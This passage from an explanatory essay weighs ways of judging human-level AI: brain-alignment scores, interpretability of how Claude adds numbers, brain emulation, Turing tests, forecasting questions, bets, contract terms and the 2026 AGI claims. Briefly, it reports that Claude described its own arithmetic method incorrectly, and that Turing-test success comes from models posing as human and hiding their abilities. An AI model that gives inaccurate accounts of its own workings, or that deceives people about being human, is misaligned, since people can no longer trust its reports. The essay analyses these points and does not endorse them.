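Centaur differs from people most clearly in lacking some human limits. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction times. According to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur recalled 256 digits, where most people manage about seven, and gave a reaction time of one millisecond. Centaur therefore doesn't share the limits of human short-term memory, however well it predicts people's choices.

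A close match would be harder to interpret. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises much the same objection as Block, that outputs alone may not distinguish a cognitive system from a non-cognitive one. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. Both objections seem right about what a match can prove, but a mismatch is still good evidence of a difference.

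It would be a poor definition of human-level AI to require that a system's behaviour be no easier to tell apart from a person's than another person's would be, because a system could fail by remembering too much. Centaur also shows that a system can come to resemble people more closely without becoming more capable. Its training made it much better at predicting people's behaviour, but Binz and colleagues found that its scores on ordinary AI benchmarks stayed about the same as Llama's.

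### Comparing a model's activity with a brain's

Brain recordings offer evidence about internal processing as well as behaviour. Researchers show people or monkeys a set of images or sentences and record the response in each brain region. They then give a model the same material and record the activity in one of its layers. A regression finds the weights that best convert one into the other:

predicted brain response = W × model activity + b

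*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) chooses W and b to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large weights. The penalty makes the regression less likely to fit noise. The paper then predicts the responses to images left out of the fitting and correlates its predictions with the actual responses.

Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because a brain responds a little differently each time it sees the same image. Researchers therefore divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation the recordings allow. A correlation of 0.3 with a ceiling of 0.5 becomes a score of 60%.

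Representational similarity analysis compares a model with a brain without fitting weights. For each pair of images or videos, researchers calculate 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of brain activity. If a brain region responds similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a car, the cat–dog number is low and the cat–car number is high. The researchers do the same for the model and then correlate the two sets of numbers. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) used 102 test videos, which gives 5,151 pairs to compare.

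Brain-Score, a platform launched in 2018, ranks models by how closely they match brain recordings. It began with vision and later added language. Gokce and colleagues have since compared more than 600 vision models with eight sets of recordings. Scores rose with more training but levelled off for every type of recording. CORnet-S, whose design imitates biology, did well after very little training, but standard designs could overtake it with more training. The largest gains came from using more brain data to fit the regression that maps a model's activity to the recordings, so a score depends on the experiment as well as the model.

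The best-known result for language comes from a 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, who tested 43 models. On one set of brain recordings, an early OpenAI model called GPT2-XL accounted for all the variation that the noise ceiling allowed. Models better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that people also process language by predicting what comes next.

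In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found a serious flaw in the 2021 study. It had split the data at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it. Brain activity at nearby moments is similar for reasons that have little to do with language. A baseline that used only which sentences were close together in time predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better.

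When Hadidi and colleagues kept whole passages together, this baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed positive. Simple features such as a word's position and the rate of words accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL could still predict, though on one dataset that figure also includes fixed word meanings. The link with next-word prediction disappeared among models that take context into account. The researchers' conclusions cover only the three datasets from the 2021 study, and they note that research using longer stories often finds the link.

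The same flaw weakens a finding about how much training text a model needs. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024) reported that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters in ten years, predicted brain responses nearly as well as a model could with any amount of training. Hadidi and colleagues list this study among those that used random splits.

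*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used a much stricter test, in which a model had to beat several control models, reproduce relationships between parts of the brain and resemble a brain almost as closely as one brain resembles another. None of the 146 comparisons passed. The test may be too demanding, because on one of the three main datasets even comparisons between human brains failed the parts that applied to them.

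Very different models can also get nearly the same score. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. A family of models trained to predict missing parts of videos scored highest. In most brain regions, however, several other models were statistically as good, including ones trained to match pictures with captions or to work out the three-dimensional shape of a scene. These models differ in their design, training data and goals, so a high score does not show how a system works. A low score is more useful because it can rule out the claim that a particular layer represents images much as a particular brain region does.

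Brain recordings suggest a natural threshold, called the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if it resembles a person's brain as closely as another person's brain does. In Höfling and colleagues' study, the best vision models reached or exceeded this level in almost every region when scored by regression, but did less well under representational similarity analysis. The team then checked whether a model that matched one region also had the right pattern of similarity to all the others. These patterns were very stable between people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

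Whether a model passes therefore depends on the measure. A pass also applies only to the brain regions and tasks in the experiment. A vision model could match the visual cortex perfectly and still be unable to hold a conversation, so a pass does not show that a model is human-level AI.

### Tracing how a model adds two numbers

Researchers can record every internal value of an AI model and change any of them, whereas they cannot record every neuron in a person's brain. Interpretability researchers use this access to look for features, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as "rabbit" or "a number ending in 6". They then suppress or insert a feature and check whether the output changes as they expect.

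Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two processes run in parallel:

- One estimates the size of the answer and gets a total near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

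Claude's actual method partly resembles human arithmetic, since many people know single-digit sums by heart and can estimate a total before working it out. But Claude does both in parallel, which differs from the school method, and it described its method incorrectly. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to find its own way to do it. People also misdescribe their own thinking, so the error alone does not make Claude unlike a person. It does mean that a model's account of its reasoning is not reliable evidence of how it works.

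Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that winds round like a spring. The models add by combining rotations, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward 8 hours from 7 brings it to 3. On a dial with ten positions, moving 8 places from 7 ends at 5, the last digit of 15. Small models trained only on addition can instead learn to carry, so even models of broadly the same design may add in different ways.

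On other tasks, Claude's methods look more like a person's. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it chose "rabbit" as the last word before starting the line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first identified Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the concept of Texas with California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which shows that Claude had not simply memorised the answer to that question.

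Interpretability gives the most direct evidence about a model's procedures, but Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and some of what it found may have come from the tools themselves. A person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers would also need an equally detailed account of how people do each task, and psychologists do not have one for most tasks. Without it, nobody can calculate what percentage of a model's procedures are human-like, let alone decide what percentage would be enough.

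### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would take the opposite approach and start from a human mind. An ordinary simulation may only reproduce a brain's outputs, whereas an emulation also has to reproduce the internal activity that produces them. Building one takes four stages:

1. **Scan:** researchers image the brain finely enough to see individual connections, usually by cutting it into very thin slices and using electron microscopes.
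2. **Reconstruct:** software traces each neuron through the images to make a wiring map, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers must also work out how the mapped neurons respond to their inputs.
3. **Simulate:** a computer runs the resulting model.
4. **Validate:** researchers compare the model's activity and behaviour with those of the original brain or of similar animals.

The last stage depends on the comparisons of behaviour and brain activity already described, so it shares their weaknesses. A faithful wiring map would make a chance match less likely, because it would leave modellers less freedom to fit the data by other means.

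The available maps and models are still far from the human scale. The table gives the position at the end of 2025.

| Brain | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Models based on the wiring map reproduce specific behaviours |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole-brain wiring map; models reproduce some known circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | Detailed simulation of the whole cortex, but no whole-brain wiring map |
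| Human | about 86 billion | Simulations near human scale with simplified neurons, but no whole-brain wiring map |

The mouse simulation ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and modelled a cortex at rest, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Simulating a resting cortex does not show whether the model could control a mouse's body.

Human-scale simulations are even easier to misread, because a computer can simulate 86 billion artificial neurons without anybody knowing how the neurons in a human brain are connected. The computing power needed varies enormously with the level of detail, but *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* notes that the main hardware limits for simulating mammal brains are now memory and the speed of communication between chips, rather than arithmetic.

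Lack of data is a bigger obstacle to brain emulation than hardware. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. It describes faithful models of brains with under a million neurons as increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they represent connections well but that researchers have done little to test their behaviour.

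Forecasters can track the cost of mapping. The same summary puts it at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030, a halving roughly every three years. At $1 per neuron, a human map would cost about $86 billion. If the cost kept falling at that rate, it would reach $1 billion in about 2050.

To reach $1 per neuron by 2030, costs would have to fall much faster from recent estimates. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which put the cost of a mouse map at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's mistakes. That is about $100–300 per neuron. Since corrections make up more than 95% of the total, the projection depends mainly on whether AI can take over that work.

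Emulation is the only one of the four methods with a threshold that would by itself establish human-level ability. A validated emulation of a healthy adult could do roughly everything that adult's mind could, though perhaps slowly and at enormous cost. Forecasts should count emulation as achieved only when the system's behaviour has been validated, not just when it has as many neurons as a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away. If so, AI built in other ways may well meet most performance definitions first.

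## Fixed tests and rules for deciding that a milestone has been reached

Most performance definitions do not specify who decides whether a system has met them. This matters little in a research paper, but both sides of a bet or contract need an answer they will accept. This usually requires criteria fixed in advance, a named judge, a deadline for the judge's decision, and access to the system.

In late August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that by the end of the year the company would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Altman gave a date but no criteria, and he is also the judge. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the claim unless the company lets them use the system.

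A question can also be easy to decide but reveal little about AI. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. The answer was no, but it would have been yes if GPT-5 had been much weaker and OpenAI had made the claim anyway.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed the best-known fixed test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing did not set an exact pass mark, but he predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

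The rules greatly affect the difficulty of the test. In a simpler version, the interrogator talks to only one witness and decides whether it is human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that GPT-4 convinced 54% of interrogators that it was human in such a test. The version with two witnesses is probably harder for the machine, because interrogators can compare the witnesses directly and know that exactly one is a machine. In earlier two-witness tests, interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

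The length of the conversation also matters. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI wrote in 2013 that the Loebner Prize, a contest begun in 1990, offered $100,000 for a program that could fool half the judges in 30 minutes of free conversation and also interpret sound and images. No program had won the $100,000 by then.

Jones and Bergen used Turing's three-party format with a five-minute limit. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research panel, who played 1,023 games. Each model received either a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, or a longer one that also described the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

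| AI witness | Undergraduates | Online panel | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score of 50% could mean that interrogators could not tell the machine from the person, or that they were not trying. The test included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check for this. Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human only 23% of the time, so most of them could recognise a weak machine. They chose GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than the real person, in both groups.

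Without the persona, both models fail if they must fool 50% of interrogators. If 30% is enough, as people often infer from Turing's prediction, both pass overall but fail with the undergraduates.

Few researchers now treat passing the Turing test as proof of human-level AI. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a system can substitute for a person without being noticed. Interrogators in their study made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some correctly identified the human because that person had made a mistake or did not know something. A model that showed everything it knew would be recognised as a machine, so abilities that count towards human-level AI under other definitions can make it less likely to pass.

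The models' other results support this view. Seven months after Jones and Bergen published their results, even the best AI agent failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Block had already used his lookup table to show that a machine could, in principle, pass a conversation test without being intelligent.

Chess had lost its status as a milestone in a similar way. Muehlhauser quotes a 1958 paper in which Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to exceeding human intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov about 20 years later and could do nothing but play chess.

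### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus tries to avoid depending on any one test by requiring several. One of its questions, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do four things:

- **Conversation:** pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award.
- **Common sense:** score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical item asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."
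- **Mathematics:** reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using only images of the pages, and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- **Learning a game:** explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had passed the first three tests and only the game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. But these are three different models, and the question requires a single system to pass all four tests.

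The SAT requirement also works less well than it once did, because its limit on exams in the training data has become harder to meet as training sets have grown. Leading models can do much harder mathematics than the SAT requires, but they train on so much web text that it probably includes more than ten SAT exams. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to check.

The game requirement may be unmet mainly because nobody has tested it, rather than because it is too hard. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with very few moves, so a leading model might well explore 24 rooms of an old Atari game within the time limit. Somebody still has to run the test under the stated conditions and publish the result, and AI companies have little to gain from doing so.

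The forecasts suggest that this is delaying the question's resolution. In autumn 2025, Metaculus users expected the weak milestone in October 2027. In the second half of 2026, their estimate was 3 September 2027, only six weeks earlier, even though AI had improved greatly. Users were probably forecasting when somebody would complete the tests and Metaculus would accept the results, as well as when AI would have the abilities.

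The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has moved much more. Its estimate went from June 2033 in the autumn of 2025 to 15 April 2030 in a version from after 10 November 2026. It also requires one unified system to meet four criteria:

- **Conversation:** pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and judges deliberately ask questions that favour the humans.
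- **Robotics:** assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- **Knowledge:** average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and get at least 75% in every subject.
- **Programming:** solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, explains that at least some humans must be able to complete each requirement. This does not imply that any single person could complete all four.

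The Turing test here lasts 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's. Commercial models could be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Their developers train them to admit that they are AI and to refuse some requests, so a judge could unmask a model by asking for something that most people would do but the model would refuse. A developer might therefore need a special version of its model to pass the test.

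Each of the other requirements could also delay the milestone on its own. An AI that did all the world's office work but could not build the model car would not count. Errors in the answer key could make a system fail the knowledge test. If 30% of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score 70% in that subject and miss the 75% threshold.

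Metaculus reduces this risk by accepting a single demonstration, or a sufficiently similar one, for the conversation and robotics requirements. Its staff decide whether the Turing test was well designed. These rules make it less likely that a technicality will keep the question from resolving, but the resolution date then depends partly on the staff's judgment. The criteria have also changed since Barnett (2020) opened the question in August 2020. They now include APPS, which was not published until 2021.

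Another Metaculus forecast shows how demanding the general question is. Users expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after the weak milestone, which was estimated for September 2027. That gives January 2030, ten months before the same page's estimate for the general milestone, November 2030. Medians from different groups of forecasters do not add up exactly, but many users seem to think that AI could become superintelligent before anyone shows that a single system can meet all four criteria, including building the car.

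### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose a bundle that does not require every item. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who doubts many claims about AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. At the end of 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide:

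1. Watch a new film, follow its plot twists and humour, and answer questions about it.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
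6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

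Brundage must donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Brundage loses, and Marcus must donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Marcus loses. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is more than 10 in 11, or about 91%.

Allowing two failures makes the bet much less sensitive to an untested item. Suppose a system has every ability on a list, but each item has a 10% chance of going untested or failing on a technicality, independently of the others. The system would meet a requirement of four out of four 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>) and a requirement of eight out of ten 93% of the time.

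The bet has a different weakness, which is that AI must produce prize-winning work to pass. Tasks 7 to 9 all require such work, and AI may fail only two of the ten tasks. A reader told Marcus and Brundage that very few people could do any of these three tasks, so success would show much more than AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester also objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester notes that Marcus had helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' educated-adult definition before he returned to the ten tasks in September 2026.

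The objection is right about those three tasks. But Marcus and Brundage had published the list almost two years before the claim that AGI had arrived, so Marcus did not invent it to reject that claim. The bet is also useful even if its standard is above the human level, as long as nobody treats failure to meet that standard as proof that AI is below the human level.

Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This is hard to reconcile with some recent results unless the tasks are read strictly. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is close to what task 4 requires, but it was tested on simple games, not "almost any" video game. Astra also formalised the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, after a more capable OpenAI model had found it, but one formalised proof does not show that Astra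 could formalise an arbitrary one. The panel will have to decide how many examples are enough, which could determine who wins.

### The AGI terms in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Much more was at stake in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received valuable rights to its technology. Huxiu reports that OpenAI insisted on limiting those rights because its charter commits it to making AGI benefit all of humanity. Microsoft could profit from systems that fell short of AGI, but no single company was to own systems that reached it.

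| Date | What would end or limit Microsoft's rights | How the parties would decide |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI reaches AGI | OpenAI's board declares it |
| 2023, as reported | Systems can generate about $100 billion in profit | A financial threshold |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reaches AGI | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it |
| April 2026 | Fixed dates: 2032 for the licence, 2030 for revenue sharing | The calendar |

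According to Huxiu, the original contract between OpenAI and Microsoft did not define AGI. It let OpenAI's own board decide when AGI had been reached, and the board had a reason to declare AGI, since doing so would free OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. Microsoft had an equally strong reason to dispute such a declaration.

The reported profit threshold made AGI more measurable, but profit is the wrong measure for most purposes because it depends on a company's prices and costs as well as its technology. If several companies had human-level systems and competed on price, they might all earn less than $100 billion, while a very popular but limited product could earn more. The threshold also concerned what systems could earn, which has to be forecast and cannot be verified the way past profits can, so people could still disagree about whether it had been met.

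The October 2025 agreement brought in a panel from outside OpenAI as judge, but the panel still needs criteria to apply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the agreement was private, so people outside the two companies could neither read all of it nor appeal. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed.

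The companies removed AGI as a trigger two months later. Under the April amendment, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and its term and the remaining payments no longer depend on what AI can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the public documents contain no reason for the change and no information on whether the panel still has a role. The companies may have found AGI impossible to define well enough, or they may have had ordinary commercial reasons. The new rule is much clearer because it uses a date, 2032, which can be checked without an expert panel.

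### The claims of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu. He also said that people might look back and decide that AGI had been created at about this time. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets this as a claim about history, which can only be checked later, like identifying the first smartphone after the smartphone era has begun.

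Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived", credited Astra and congratulated OpenAI. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming (Stratechery, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

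Huang's September post was his second announcement of the year that AGI had arrived, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he had used a definition of AGI as an AI that could create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the September post left out this definition.

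The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which is linked to a conference and a journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, including the Turing test, Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage.

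The comparison found strong evidence on some abilities, with Astra scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. But nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed abilities. For the Turing test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes solution, which a different model had found. Mollick's count for the weak Metaculus question had the same problem, because it combined results from models that had each met only part of the standard.

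Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived with the language models of the time, because they could do things their developers had not directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters language gains a much broader ability. On this view, the first large language models were already general, though not very good at anything.

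Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Nature* in early 2026, months before Astra, by comparing models with an individual human. By this standard, AGI already existed before Astra, which was a better version of it. The standard is reasonable for judging whether machines can be generally intelligent. But an employer cannot use it to judge whether a machine could do a particular job, because a person can be generally intelligent and still be unable to do that job.

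Critics of the September claims used stricter standards. Joscha Bach, a researcher who has long worked on AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and need less computing power. Goertzel had tried Astra and found that it only did things he could already do, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first remark could support either side, since a machine that can do whatever an AI researcher can do, and do it faster, sounds fairly close to human-level.

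The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). This prediction is easier to check than Brockman's claim, but one such failure would show that Astra was not AGI only if the definition required it to match people at everything. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, thought the available evidence could not establish that Astra was AGI, because the term lacked a stable enough definition.

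OpenAI's leaders did not agree either. Altman had said about a week earlier the company was not quite at AGI, while its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put it 80% of the way there. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

Financial markets offer an indirect check on one version of the claim. Economists told Roytburg that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates should reflect it, but investors did not seem to be reacting. This is some evidence that investors do not expect such growth soon, but weak evidence about whether Astra is human-level, because growth also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI.

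### A framework for judging the claims

In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposed a procedure for judging definitions of AGI, called DAF-AGI. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** could competent people run a test and agree on the result?
- **Generality:** does the definition require a wide range of abilities, listed before anyone sees the results, or success in unfamiliar situations?
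- **Autonomy:** does it state whether the system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts? Either answer can earn a high rating, but a definition that does not address the question gets a low one.
- **Standard of comparison:** does it state precisely which people the system must match, or what score it needs?
- **Stability:** will the same rule give comparable results over time, with every change recorded and applied only to future systems?

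A sixth part, the governance audit, has no rating. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. The paper does not combine these results into a total, because a well-designed test could then hide a conflict of interest.

No definition in the paper gets a high rating on all five criteria. The definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet do best, with high ratings for everything except autonomy and stability. OpenAI's charter gets a partial rating on all five.

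The table applies the framework's rules to Huang's post and two of the bundles. Other people might rate some items a level higher or lower.

| Criterion | Huang's post | General Metaculus question | Marcus–Brundage bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | Low: no test | Partial: two exact benchmarks, but judges must assess the other items | Partial: judges must decide what deserves an Oscar |
| Generality | Low: no list of abilities | High: four varied areas, all required | High: ten varied tasks, eight required |
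| Autonomy | Low: not addressed | Partial: clear mainly for robotics | Partial: clear for tasks 7–9 |
| Standard of comparison | Low: none | Partial: exact scores for only two items | Partial: prizes for three tasks, vaguer standards for the rest |
| Stability | Low: no rule to keep | Partial: criteria changed after opening | High: fixed list and end date |

Huang's claim and the bet between Marcus and Brundage differ just as much in who judges them. Huang judged his own claim, which advertised chips that his company sells. Marcus and Brundage also have reputations at stake, but they agreed in advance to let a panel decide. According to Forrester, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang may have been right, but nobody can find out until somebody supplies a definition.

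The framework also helps assess the argument that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The comparison sounds demanding, but the test is easy because it covers only a selection of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison but require AI to match the adult in all ten of their areas. The argument succeeds only if outperforming the adult on many tasks is enough, without a match in every area.

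The paper cites low scores on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 as a further reason to reject the argument, but AI systems now do very well on that test and its successor.

The framework itself has had little testing. One author chose the definitions, wrote the rules and assigned the ratings, and acknowledges that independent assessors might disagree. The framework treats definitions as tools for reaching public verdicts, but other uses call for different rules. A government that wanted safety measures in place before AGI arrived could reasonably choose a threshold that might trigger them too early. Two companies deciding who owns a technology would want to avoid wrongly declaring that AGI had arrived, and a forecaster might accept a rougher definition if it followed a measurable trend.
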